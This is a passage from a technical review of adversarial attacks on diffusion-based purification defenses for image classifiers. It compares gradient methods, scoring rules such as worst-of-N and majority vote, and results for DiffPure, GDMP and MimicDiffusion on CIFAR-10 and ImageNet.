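Measured robustness also depended on the attack. With surrogate gradients, PGD plus EOT reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 63.60%. The gap was much smaller at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with accuracy at 79.45% under PGD plus EOT and 81.70% under AutoAttack. Part of the difference may come from the number of updates, which was 200 for PGD and 100 for AutoAttack. Noisy gradients may explain more of it, since AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 48.05% with only ten updates when each gradient was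 averaged over 128 runs. Lee and Kim recommended PGD plus EOT, with exact gradients where memory allows and a surrogate otherwise.

The measured robustness of their own purifier depends on which surrogate they choose for the attack. Across the six they tried, robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%. The purifier runs eight rounds of purification with 470 network calls in total, but the surrogate that gave the strongest attack used only seven. The published 55.82% therefore comes from a very rough approximation, and exact gradients might well lower it.

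### Exact gradients by recomputation

Checkpointing makes exact gradients practical by using more time but less memory. The attacker first runs the purifier normally, keeping only the image after each denoising step and discarding the network's internal results. For 100 steps on CIFAR-10, these images take up little more than a megabyte. The attacker then works backward through the steps. For each step, the program reruns the network on the stored image while recording the internal results, multiplies the incoming gradient by that step's derivatives, and frees the memory.

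The technique keeps only one step's internal results in memory at a time, but it requires one additional forward pass through the purifier. Kang and colleagues were the first to use it against diffusion purifiers, and it reduced memory use more than tenfold.

They also tried to shorten the path that the gradient has to travel. A loss computed from the classifier's output reaches the input only after passing through every denoising step. One could attach classifiers to the intermediate images instead, but an ordinary classifier handles noisy images poorly, and training one for each noise level is expensive. DiffAttack therefore adds a loss that needs no classifier:

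L_dev = average over t of [ w(t) · d( x_t, x′_t ) ]

Here x_t is the image at noise level t as noise is added up to level t*, x′_t is the image at the same level during denoising, d is a distance and w(t) is a weight. Maximizing this loss pushes the denoising path away from the noising path.

Kang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem that bounds the difference between the distributions of images on the two paths. The bound grows with the network's score error and the size of the perturbation, so the difference can be large only if at least one of these is large. But the theorem does not involve the classifier, so the purified image could change a lot and still show the same kind of object.

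Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points compared with earlier attacks. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) later retested DiffAttack's per-step losses with corrected gradients. They scored by majority vote, so the attack had to change the most common label among several purified copies. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% with or without the per-step losses. GDMP's was 14.45% with them and 16.80% without, a difference of six images out of 256. For one ImageNet classifier, the losses weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy instead of 32.81%.

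The per-step losses plausibly compensated for bad gradients. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure and reached 46.88%. Once the gradient through the whole chain is accurate, the extra losses mostly pull the attack away from its goal.

### Faults in earlier code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations, found several ways this fails, and wrote a corrected module called DiffGrad.

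One fault is a rounding error. A widely used solver library converts the starting time into its own number format, so checkpointing code that keeps ordinary floating-point numbers recomputes each step at a slightly different time. On a test image purified at a noise level of 0.1, the resulting error was as long as the correct gradient. If the faulty gradient has the same length as the correct one, an error of that size puts them 60 degrees apart, and the faulty one would still be of some use. Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the two were almost perpendicular therefore does not follow from the size of the error. They also say only that several published attacks "likely" used the library, so it is uncertain how many had this fault.

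A second fault affects purifiers with guidance. In GDMP, the input affects the result both through its noised copy and through the guide, which pulls each intermediate image toward the input. Earlier code computed gradients only through the noised copy. The guide is a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which deep-learning software does not track by default. On one image, omitting the guide's path produced an error more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so the gradient's size alone does not matter, but an error that large overwhelms the correct direction.

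Plain DiffPure adds its noise separately in each step, so the recomputation can draw different noise without changing that step's derivatives. If the guide uses random numbers, however, the recomputation must use the same ones, so DiffGrad records and replays them.

DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, also computed the gradient incorrectly. Its code ran the purifier in small steps but applied the derivatives of larger steps to the stored images. The resulting gradient matched neither the real purifier nor Lee and Kim's surrogate, and its error was about as large in norm as the correct gradient.

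Most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 runs of the defense per update. Kassis and colleagues repeated this estimate many times and found that its spread kept shrinking as they increased the number of runs averaged to about 64. DiffGrad processes the runs in parallel and can use 128 on CIFAR-10.

To test the effect of better gradients alone, the DiffGrad evaluation kept the usual scoring, which purifies the final image once and classifies it. Liu and colleagues had measured 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure in 2025, using gradients that were meant to be exact. With DiffGrad, AutoAttack with ten updates lowered this to 48.05%. The test changed both the code and the number of averaged runs, so it does not show how much any single fault contributed.

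The result is no better than the 46.84% Lee and Kim obtained with a surrogate. The DiffBreak paper reports a small improvement because it lists Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which is their average plus one standard deviation. With 256 test images, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the two methods are indistinguishable on this measure. Exact gradients did better under majority vote, reducing accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate, a difference of 11 images.

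For GDMP, exact gradients lowered accuracy to 19.53%, about five points lower than with the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the gradient path through the guide.

The gap to Liu and colleagues' gradients widened under a stricter test, in which the attack succeeds if even one of 20 purifications of the final image is misclassified. Moving from their attack to the stronger one lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 56.25% to 30.86% and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%. Both attacks were scored this way, so the difference comes from the attacks and not the scoring.

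### The collapse of MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients matter most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. If the gradient computation omits the path through the guide, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Song and Lai reported 92.67% robust accuracy for MimicDiffusion on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

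Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with gradients computed through the guide and averaged over 128 runs for each update. They then purified each attacked image 128 times. Only 2.73% of the images were classified correctly every time, and a majority vote was correct for 25.78%. With a larger classifier, MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy of 92.26% fell to 4.3% when every copy had to be correct and 27.73% by majority vote. DiffPure and GDMP, older purifiers that MimicDiffusion was meant to improve on, scored 47.72% and 32.81% by majority vote with the same classifier and number of copies.

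This test changed both the gradients and the scoring, but the change in scoring can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The majority vote was wrong for 74.22% of the images, and when the vote on an image is wrong, at most half of its purified copies can be classified correctly. Even if every copy of the remaining images was classified correctly, a single purification would give the right label at most 25.78% + ½ × 74.22%, or about 63% of the time. At least 29 of the lost percentage points must therefore come from a stronger attack.

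The gradient of MimicDiffusion's ℓ1 guide is made up of signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. So if the code matches the published description, tracking second derivatives should not be enough to produce a useful gradient. The attack's success implies that some usable path from input to output exists, but Kassis and colleagues do not identify it.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

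Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for these failures. They argue that the score network is itself a machine-learning model with exploitable errors, and that an attack with accurate gradients steers this network rather than the classifier. According to their theorem, the attack "modifies" the network's parameters at each step so that the purifier produces adversarial images. The usual argument for purification, by contrast, assumes that the diffusion model is a fixed process that moves any input back toward natural images.

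The attack does not actually change any parameters. The proof writes the parameters as a function of the input x, as a way of noting that the network's behavior depends on what it receives. It then considers the probability that the classifier mislabels the purified image, averaged over the purifier's random numbers. If M_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, the gradient of this average is

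∇ₓ E[ 1 − M_y( x̂(0) ) ] = −E[ ∇ₓ M_y( x̂(0) ) ]

The right-hand side is the negative of the average gradient over random runs. EOT estimates this average, so the proof restates the standard justification for EOT.

The claim that the attack targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier comes from writing the gradient in terms of how the input changes the probability of each denoising path, with the classifier held fixed. This form contains no derivatives of the classifier, but the attack computes another form that multiplies the classifier's derivatives by the purifier's. Both forms give the same gradient, so neither shows that one component is the real target.

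The theorem also does not establish how large the effect is. It would hold equally for a defense that resizes images at random, or for an ideal purifier that maps every altered image back to the same clean one. With the ideal purifier, the gradient would be zero and the attack would fail. The proof does not show that successful attacks produce unnatural images, since a purified image can look entirely natural and still belong to the wrong class.

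The theorem shows that an attacker can influence how the purifier behaves, so the purifier is not a fixed filter. The evidence that this influence is strong enough to defeat DiffPure comes from the experiments.

### BPDA in 2026

Despite these results, some papers use BPDA with EOT as their adaptive attack. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, used it to test a defense for systems that detect synthetic speech. The defense purifies each recording lightly and, if the detector's score changes a lot, purifies it again with much more noise. Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA because backpropagating through the diffusion model takes a lot of computation.

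Their attack used 20 updates with eight runs each, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. Under attack, one detector's equal error rate was 23.33% without a defense, 14.17% with DiffPure and 13.33% with the new method. The difference between the two defenses is about one recording per class.

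For another detector, the error rate was 64.17% without a defense, 26.67% with DiffPure, 25.00% with the new method and 16.67% with simple rounding of the sound wave's values. Rounding did best even though the attack was probably weaker against the diffusion defenses, since the identity is a reasonable stand-in for rounding but a poor one for a diffusion model.

Saving time is a weaker reason for using BPDA than it once was. BPDA must still run the whole purifier forward for every update. Kassis and colleagues measured about 7 seconds for one purification on ImageNet and about 16 for an attack step with exact gradients. A surrogate takes even less time. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests with a three-step purifier, BPDA took 2.2 minutes per image and true gradients took 2.3.

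Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more updates or more runs might strengthen their attack. More runs would make the average less noisy but would not supply the derivative that BPDA leaves out.

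## Repeated attempts, majority votes and low-frequency perturbations

DiffPure's predictions vary from run to run, but most published robust accuracies come from purifying the final attacked image once. This measures robustness against an attacker who gets a single attempt. Accuracy can fall substantially if the attacker can try again, and can rise if the defender purifies several copies and takes a majority vote on the predictions.

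### Three ways to score a random defense

Let p be the probability that the classifier mislabels a given attacked image after one purification. Each image has its own p.

Single-try scoring purifies each image once. Its expected value is the average of 1 − p over the test images.

Worst-of-N scoring purifies each image N times and counts it as correct only if all N labels are right. The expected score is the average of (1 − p)^N over all images, where p is the probability that an image is mislabeled after a single purification.

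With majority-vote scoring, the defense also purifies N copies of the image, but the image counts as correct if the right label is the most common prediction. Single-try and worst-of-N scores measure the same defense against different attackers, while majority voting changes the defense itself and takes more computation to run.

The table shows how much the scores can differ for a single image. It assumes that all the wrong purifications give the same wrong label and that ties go to the correct label.

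| Chance of an error in one purification | At least one error in 10 | 10-way vote wrong | 128-way vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | about 0% |
| 40% | 99% | 17% | 1% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 63% | 99% |

If a defense mislabels an image in 10% of runs, a majority vote will almost always label it correctly, but an attacker who gets ten attempts against single runs will probably get a wrong label at least once. Voting makes errors more likely on images that usually get a wrong label, because adding copies makes the majority label more certain, as *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) points out.

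A single-try accuracy of 50% could mean that half the images always get the right label and the rest never do, in which case worst-of-10 accuracy is also 50%. It could also mean that every image gets the right label half the time, in which case worst-of-10 accuracy is about 0.1% if the tries are independent.

Kassis and colleagues also object that a single purification gives a noisy estimate. The estimate is noisy for one image, but much of the noise cancels over a test set. The bigger problem is that the score doesn't reveal how p varies from image to image.

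### When an attacker can resubmit

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs to see only the label each time. This works when queries take little money or effort, failed attempts carry little risk and one success is worth a lot.

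The realistic number of attempts depends on the system. A login system can lock an account after ten failures, which is the usual argument for setting N to 10. Spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so Kassis and colleagues argue that attempts against them have no natural limit. If an attacker has only one chance, single-try accuracy is the right measure.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M attempts requires purifying each image at least M times. This robustness is (1 − p)^M, a polynomial of degree M in p, while the expected value of any score based on N purifications has degree at most N. With fewer than M purifications, the natural estimate tends to be too high. In the paper's attack on DiffPure, 46.3% of the images got both right and wrong labels across purifications, and single-try scoring overstated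 robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

Voting reduces the risk from resubmission but doesn't remove it. If a classifier mislabels an image 40% of the time, a 10-way vote mislabels it 17% of the time, so an attacker who can submit it to that vote ten times succeeds with probability 84%. Lucas and colleagues observed this with randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts lowered accuracy below that of a version that used the same noise every time.

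Their remedy is to reuse the same noise, so the label for a given image never changes. The noise must not depend on the image, because if the defense derived its random seed from the pixel values, an attacker could get new noise by slightly changing one pixel.

### DiffHammer's selective attack

An attacker who wants only one success in ten attempts may not need to fool most purification runs. In DiffHammer, which builds on this idea, Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over many runs, as EOT does, can waste effort on runs that require incompatible perturbations.

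Suppose that brightening a patch of the image causes a wrong label in half the runs, and darkening it causes a wrong label in the other half. The gradients cancel when averaged, so the averaged attack leaves the patch unchanged and causes a wrong label in neither half. If the attacker brightened the patch instead, each attempt would have a one-in-two chance of success, and at least one of ten attempts would very likely succeed.

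DiffHammer looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can fool. For each update it does the following:

1. It purifies ten copies of the current image and computes the classifier's loss and its gradient at each purified copy.
2. Using a linear approximation of each loss, it searches for one further change that would fool as many of the ten as possible.
3. It gives each run a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
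4. It combines the gradients with these weights and passes the result to an ordinary attack, by default AutoAttack.

DiffHammer combines the classifier's gradients at the ten purified images and backpropagates the total through one representative purifier run. This takes about a tenth of the time needed to backpropagate through all ten runs. Compared with DiffHammer's method, using all ten runs lowered DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy by only another 1.2 points, while omitting the purifier's derivative, as BPDA does, raised it by 12.7 points.

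A theorem in the paper shows that averaging can do worse than attacking one group of runs if the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart. The theorem assumes that the loss for each group has a single peak, and it does not establish that diffusion purifiers behave this way. The supporting evidence comes from experiments in which gradients from different runs of DiffPure formed distinct clusters and averaged attacks often lost the progress made one update earlier.

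Wang, Fu and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 150 updates over three restarts. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 31.05% for PGD and 36.72% for BPDA, both with averaged gradients. Against GDMP, the same three attacks reduced accuracy to 27.54%, 36.91% and 51.95%, respectively. DiffHammer usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 updates.

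Some of that failure occurs even without an attack. On unattacked images, a single purification gave the right label 90.98% of the time for DiffPure and 93.26% for GDMP. Worst-of-10 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if all ten purifications give the right label, was 76.56% for DiffPure and 83.79% for GDMP.

DiffHammer's advantage was larger on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 31.25%, compared with 46.09% for the best competing attack.

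### DiffBreak's results

Kassis and colleagues replied that accurate gradients make such refinements unnecessary. They reran the attacks with DiffGrad, their corrected gradient code, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Each attack made up to 100 updates, with ten purifications per update to estimate the gradient and check for success. "Plain" in the table means AutoAttack with exact, averaged gradients.

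| Defense | Attack | Worst-of-10 | 10-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| DiffPure | Plain | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |
| GDMP | Plain | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The plain attack beat DiffHammer's published results by a wide margin, so better gradients clearly help, but it is less clear whether they make selection useless. On DiffPure under worst-of-10 scoring, DiffHammer with corrected gradients succeeded on 18 more images than the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues dismiss differences of this kind as random variation, but this one is about 2.3 standard errors even if the two tests are treated as independent. The difference, 7.0 points, is also close to the 8.4-point advantage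 over PGD in the original DiffHammer paper. The DiffBreak paper hides this similarity because it swaps the original PGD figures for DiffPure and GDMP with each other. DiffHammer's advantage disappeared on GDMP.

The plain attack does better than DiffHammer under majority voting. The two attacks differ by three images on DiffPure, and DiffHammer does much worse on GDMP. This would be expected from DiffHammer's design, since an attack that doesn't target every run is less likely to succeed on a majority of them.

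Kassis and colleagues also use their theorem to argue against the idea that some runs are vulnerable and others are not. But the theorem only restates the case for averaging, and an attack that follows the averaged gradient can still get stuck between two incompatible perturbations.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they averaged 16 runs per gradient and used eight purifications for scoring. The attack was AutoAttack with exact gradients.

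| Defense | Classifier | Worst-of-8 | 8-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure | DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP | DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% |

Nie and colleagues originally reported robust accuracy of 40.93% to 44.39% for DiffPure on ImageNet. Another group found a similar weakness in a small, separate test. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates the worst-case robustness of a diffusion purifier at 14.1% after 100 PGD updates.

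### Lucky draws during the attack

These worst-of-N figures are lower than the definition alone would suggest, because the attack checks for success after every update and stops at the first success. With 100 updates and ten purifications per update, there are up to 1,000 random draws for each image. An image with a 0.1% chance of being misclassified per purification would have a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once in 1,000 draws.

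BPDA is a poor attack on DiffPure under a majority vote, leaving 72.27% accuracy, but it lowers worst-of-10 accuracy to 32.81%. Some of that drop probably comes from the number of draws rather than the perturbation. A fair control would purify each unaltered image as many times as each attacked image, but Kassis and colleagues compute the clean accuracy for their worst-of-N tests from a single purification.

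Votes have the same problem. If an image's error rate stayed at 30% throughout the attack, each 10-way vote would be wrong 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 votes would be wrong with probability 99%. The attack would count as a success, although 95% of later votes would classify the same image correctly. This matters for a real attacker, who can test images on a private copy of the defense but can't control the random numbers in the deployed one.

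Larger votes are harder to beat by luck. Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of copies:

| Copies | DiffPure, worst-of-N | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst-of-N | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Accuracy under a vote rises with the number of copies, although the attack with 128 copies also had better gradients. Part of the rise is the real benefit of voting, and part probably comes from fewer attacks succeeding by luck. In the worst-of-N column for DiffPure, going from ten copies to 128 gave the attacker almost 13 times as many draws but no additional successes. About one image in six therefore seems to be stable against this attack, with an error rate too small to show up in thousands of purifications.

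Voting adds a modest amount of time when the copies run in parallel. On an A100 GPU, purifying one copy of a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds, ten copies took 6.54 seconds and 128 took 26.53 seconds. Voting also raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.06% with one copy to 92.19% with 128.

One way to remove the luck is to finish the attack first and then score the final image on new random draws. The MEFA study does this. For a purifier based on an energy-based model, scoring a finished image took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for the usual combined procedure. When the study rescored images from DiffAttack, robust accuracy was substantially higher than in the attack's own results. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also scores its attacks on new draws.

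Stopping at the first success understates a defense's robustness to a single submission, while testing only one attempt overstates its robustness to repeated submissions. Kassis and colleagues also describe worst-of-N scores as understating robustness, and they prefer majority voting. Even with voting, they find that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the originally reported 70.64%, and at least some of the remaining robustness depends on the attack being limited to pixel changes within a norm budget.

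### Why smooth changes survive purification

Any image is a sum of patterns, ranging from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to differences between neighboring pixels (high frequencies). Natural images have most of their contrast in the low frequencies, whereas the noise that DiffPure adds is equally strong at all frequencies. So after noising, the fine detail of a picture is lost but its coarse layout is still clear.

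A denoiser has to decide how much of each pattern to keep. In the simplest case, where it treats the patterns separately and assumes Gaussian distributions, the best choice is to multiply each one by

S / (S + σ²)

where S is the typical variance of that pattern in natural images and σ² is the variance of the noise. If S is 100 times σ², the denoiser keeps 99% of the pattern. If S is a tenth of σ², it keeps 9%. It applies the same factor to the attacker's perturbation, so it removes most of the flicker but keeps almost all of a smooth change.

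The same ambiguity affects diffusion models, although they are much more sophisticated than this formula. A slight, smooth darkening of one side of an object could be an attack or an ordinary shadow. More noise doesn't solve the problem, because noise strong enough to hide a smooth change also hides the coarse content the classifier relies on. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports the same trade-off and finds that common attacks concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies, where purification works best.

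Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, an attack on image watermarks, to exploit this. The attack passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Unlike an ordinary blur, which uses the same weights everywhere, the attack optimizes separate weights for each pixel, so it can smooth heavily where people are unlikely to notice and leave edges mostly intact. It also changes pixel values directly before filtering the image, and the filters then spread those changes over the surrounding area.

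There is no norm budget. The attack minimizes

( score of the right label − highest score of any other label ) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

averaged over many purifications. LPIPS is a measure of visual difference that compares how a trained vision network responds to two images, and c is a large constant. The second term is zero as long as the LPIPS distance stays at or below 0.05. The attack discards any result above that limit.

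### Results under a majority vote

The test used 128-way votes on CIFAR-10 and 8-way votes on ImageNet, again with 256 images each. The table gives robust accuracy by vote.

| Dataset | Classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
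| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

The highest figure, 3.13%, represents eight images, and 0.39% represents one. With the larger CIFAR-10 classifier and the same number of votes, AutoAttack had left DiffPure at 47.72% and GDMP at 32.81%. Luck can't explain much of the difference on CIFAR-10, because a 128-way vote is unlikely to be wrong even once in 100 checks unless the error rate on that image is about 40% or more. Luck could matter more in the 8-way votes on ImageNet.

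*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 0.0% with both standard purifiers (a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model). The paper's own defense held up much better, including against perturbations transferred from the DiffPure version. But transferred attacks are a weak test, and a new purifier's robustness can disappear quickly once another group attacks it, as happened with MimicDiffusion.

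These results concern a different threat model from the 8/255 ℓ∞ budget. LPIPS can permit pixel changes that the ℓ∞ norm forbids, so we can't conclude that the low-frequency attack is simply stronger than AutoAttack. The attack may succeed because its perturbations are smooth or because they can be larger, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Testing smooth perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budget would help distinguish them.

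Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 limit from earlier work and did not test their own images on people, so their claim that it guarantees changes people won't notice is too strong. A perceptual limit is still a reasonable model of many attackers, who care whether a picture looks normal and have no reason to keep their changes within an Lp bound.

They also tried StAdv, an attack that moves pixels, against which Nie and colleagues had reported 55.0% robust accuracy for DiffPure. With exact gradients, StAdv defeated every purified system, even under majority voting. The distortions were hard to see in the small, blurry CIFAR-10 images but obvious on ImageNet, so the group considers the low-frequency attack more serious.

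Adversarial training did not stop the low-frequency attack either. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified two of 256 images (0.78%). Its training had presumably not included such perturbations. The test appears to have placed DiffPure in front of the classifier, so it does not directly measure the classifier's robustness on its own.

### Comparison with adversarial training

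Within the usual norm budget, adversarial training is now well ahead. As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, was 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. That model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Purifiers don't appear on the list because RobustBench generally excludes defenses that use randomness, on the grounds that they often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness.

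| Defense on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| DiffPure, 128-way vote | 92.19% | 47.72% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| DiffPure, 10-way vote | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, worst-of-10 | 89.06% (one try) | 17.19% |

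The 2023 model is the closest match because the DiffPure rows also use a WideResNet-70-16. It scores 23 points higher than DiffPure with a 128-way vote. The stopping rule in the DiffPure tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, and the standard error on 256 images is about three points, but neither is likely to explain a difference that large. With a 10-way vote, DiffPure does no better than one of the earliest adversarially trained models. Resubmitting an image widens the gap further, because a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time.

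Diffusion also contributed to the 2023 model's robustness. Its training data included 50 million synthetic images, and the paper that introduced it attributes the improvement to better diffusion models. On this benchmark, diffusion models have so far been more useful for generating training images than for cleaning test images.

Lee and Kim found that a purifier can weaken an adversarially trained classifier, and Wang, Fu and colleagues found the same with a classifier that had 60.0% robust accuracy without a purifier. With DiffPure added, accuracy under the strongest attack averaged 51.75% over ten purifications, and worst-of-10 accuracy was 35.15%. GDMP lowered accuracy less, to 58.26% on average and 45.68% for worst-of-10. Both purifiers made a deterministic classifier vulnerable to repeated attempts.

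## Where the protection comes from

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured distances and found that diffusion purification leaves images farther from the clean original than the attack did. This contradicts the usual explanation, that purification moves an attacked image back toward the original.

### Distance to the clean image

Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and purified them with DiffPure's procedure at its usual noise level of 0.1. Purification increased the ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, the change per value rose from about 5 to about 17 brightness steps out of 255. The largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

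Random noise had the same effect. Images with uniform noise of up to 8/255 were at a distance of 1.004 from the original before purification and 3.598 after. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the noise was much stronger. When the noise was four times as large, the distance fell slightly, from 4.02 to 3.82. The purifier seems to introduce an error of roughly 3.6 whatever small change it receives, because it has to replace the fine detail that its own noise destroyed.

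These measurements rule out the usual explanation if it is taken literally. They don't show that the perturbation survives, because how far an image moves doesn't reliably predict whether the classifier will mislabel it. Purification moves clean images much farther than an attacker could, yet the classifier still labels about 86% of them correctly afterward.

A second set of measurements separated the effect of the input from the effect of the random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different noise, the results lay at an average distance of 3.282 from their center. When they reused the same noise for many slightly altered copies of an image, a ball of inputs with a radius of 1.004 shrank to a radius of 0.241. Measured by variance, the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the small changes to the input did.

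For a given draw of noise, purification brings the attacked and clean images close to each other, but leaves both some distance from the original clean image. This could protect the classifier by shrinking the perturbation until it is too small to change the prediction. The randomness could also protect the classifier, by preventing the attacker from finding the perturbation that works for the noise the defense will draw.

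### Attacks with known noise

To tell these apart, Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random numbers. Each image and each denoising step had its own noise, but the defense reused that noise whenever it purified the same image, both during the attack and in the final test. The attacker therefore faced an ordinary deterministic function. They treat the accuracy that survives this test as genuine robustness and call the rest the randomness residual:

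measured robustness = robustness with known noise + randomness residual

| Dataset and attack | Noise unknown | Noise unknown, gradients averaged with EOT | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet at 4/255, BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The CIFAR-10 attack used exact gradients on 1,000 images. On ImageNet, Yuezhang and Wei could only run BPDA, on 200 images. BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, so the 29.5% is probably too high.

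In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a parallel experiment, varying how much of the noise the attacker knew. They tested 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using 20 PGD updates and averaging ten runs per update.

| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
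| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Liu and colleagues found that revealing the initial noise barely helped the attacker when the denoising steps were random. When they made denoising deterministic, so that the initial noise was the only source of randomness, revealing it removed almost all of the robustness. Either source of randomness was therefore enough to preserve much of the measured robustness. This is evidence against the idea that the initial noise protects the classifier by washing out the perturbation, because the two purifiers should then have responded similarly.

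The size of the residual depends on the attack used for comparison. Yuezhang and Wei's 48-point drop is measured from an attack that used one run per gradient, and it shrinks to about 36 points when measured from the attack with averaged gradients. Liu and colleagues' purifier had 60.25% robust accuracy with one run per gradient, 47.27% with ten, and 41.02% with 20 runs and 200 updates. An attacker who knew the noise lowered accuracy by another 24 points from 41.02%. Randomness therefore still accounts for more than half of the remaining accuracy, but some of the larger estimates partly reflect weak attacks.

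### Why averaged gradients miss the best direction

Yuezhang and Wei measured the cosine similarity between perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Perturbations optimized for two different draws of noise had an average similarity of 0.08. A perturbation computed from averaged gradients had a similarity of 0.17 to the one optimized for a particular draw. Attacks designed for one draw did little damage under another, leaving 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

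Averaging over more runs can help the attack only up to a point. Suppose the best direction for each draw combines a component common to all draws with a component unique to that draw. If two draws have a similarity of 0.08, even a perfect average would have a similarity of only √0.08, or about 0.29, to the best direction for any one draw. Liu and colleagues found that averaging more runs moved the attack closer to the best direction and lowered accuracy, but each additional run made less difference.

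However, the similarities lack a baseline. Even two successful perturbations for the same draw might point in rather different directions, since an image can usually be attacked in more than one way.

Yuezhang and Wei explain the importance of direction with a geometric model. Let u be the direction in which a deterministic classifier is weakest for a given image, and γ the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. The model assumes that movement in other directions makes little difference, so a perturbation δ causes an error if

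δ · u > γ

A perturbation of length ε then succeeds if its cosine similarity to u is greater than γ/ε, so the successful perturbations form a spherical cap centered on u.

The model predicts that accuracy will drop suddenly at the edge of the cap. A test on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier gradually turned random perturbations toward the adversarial direction. On a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn, which is fairly sudden.

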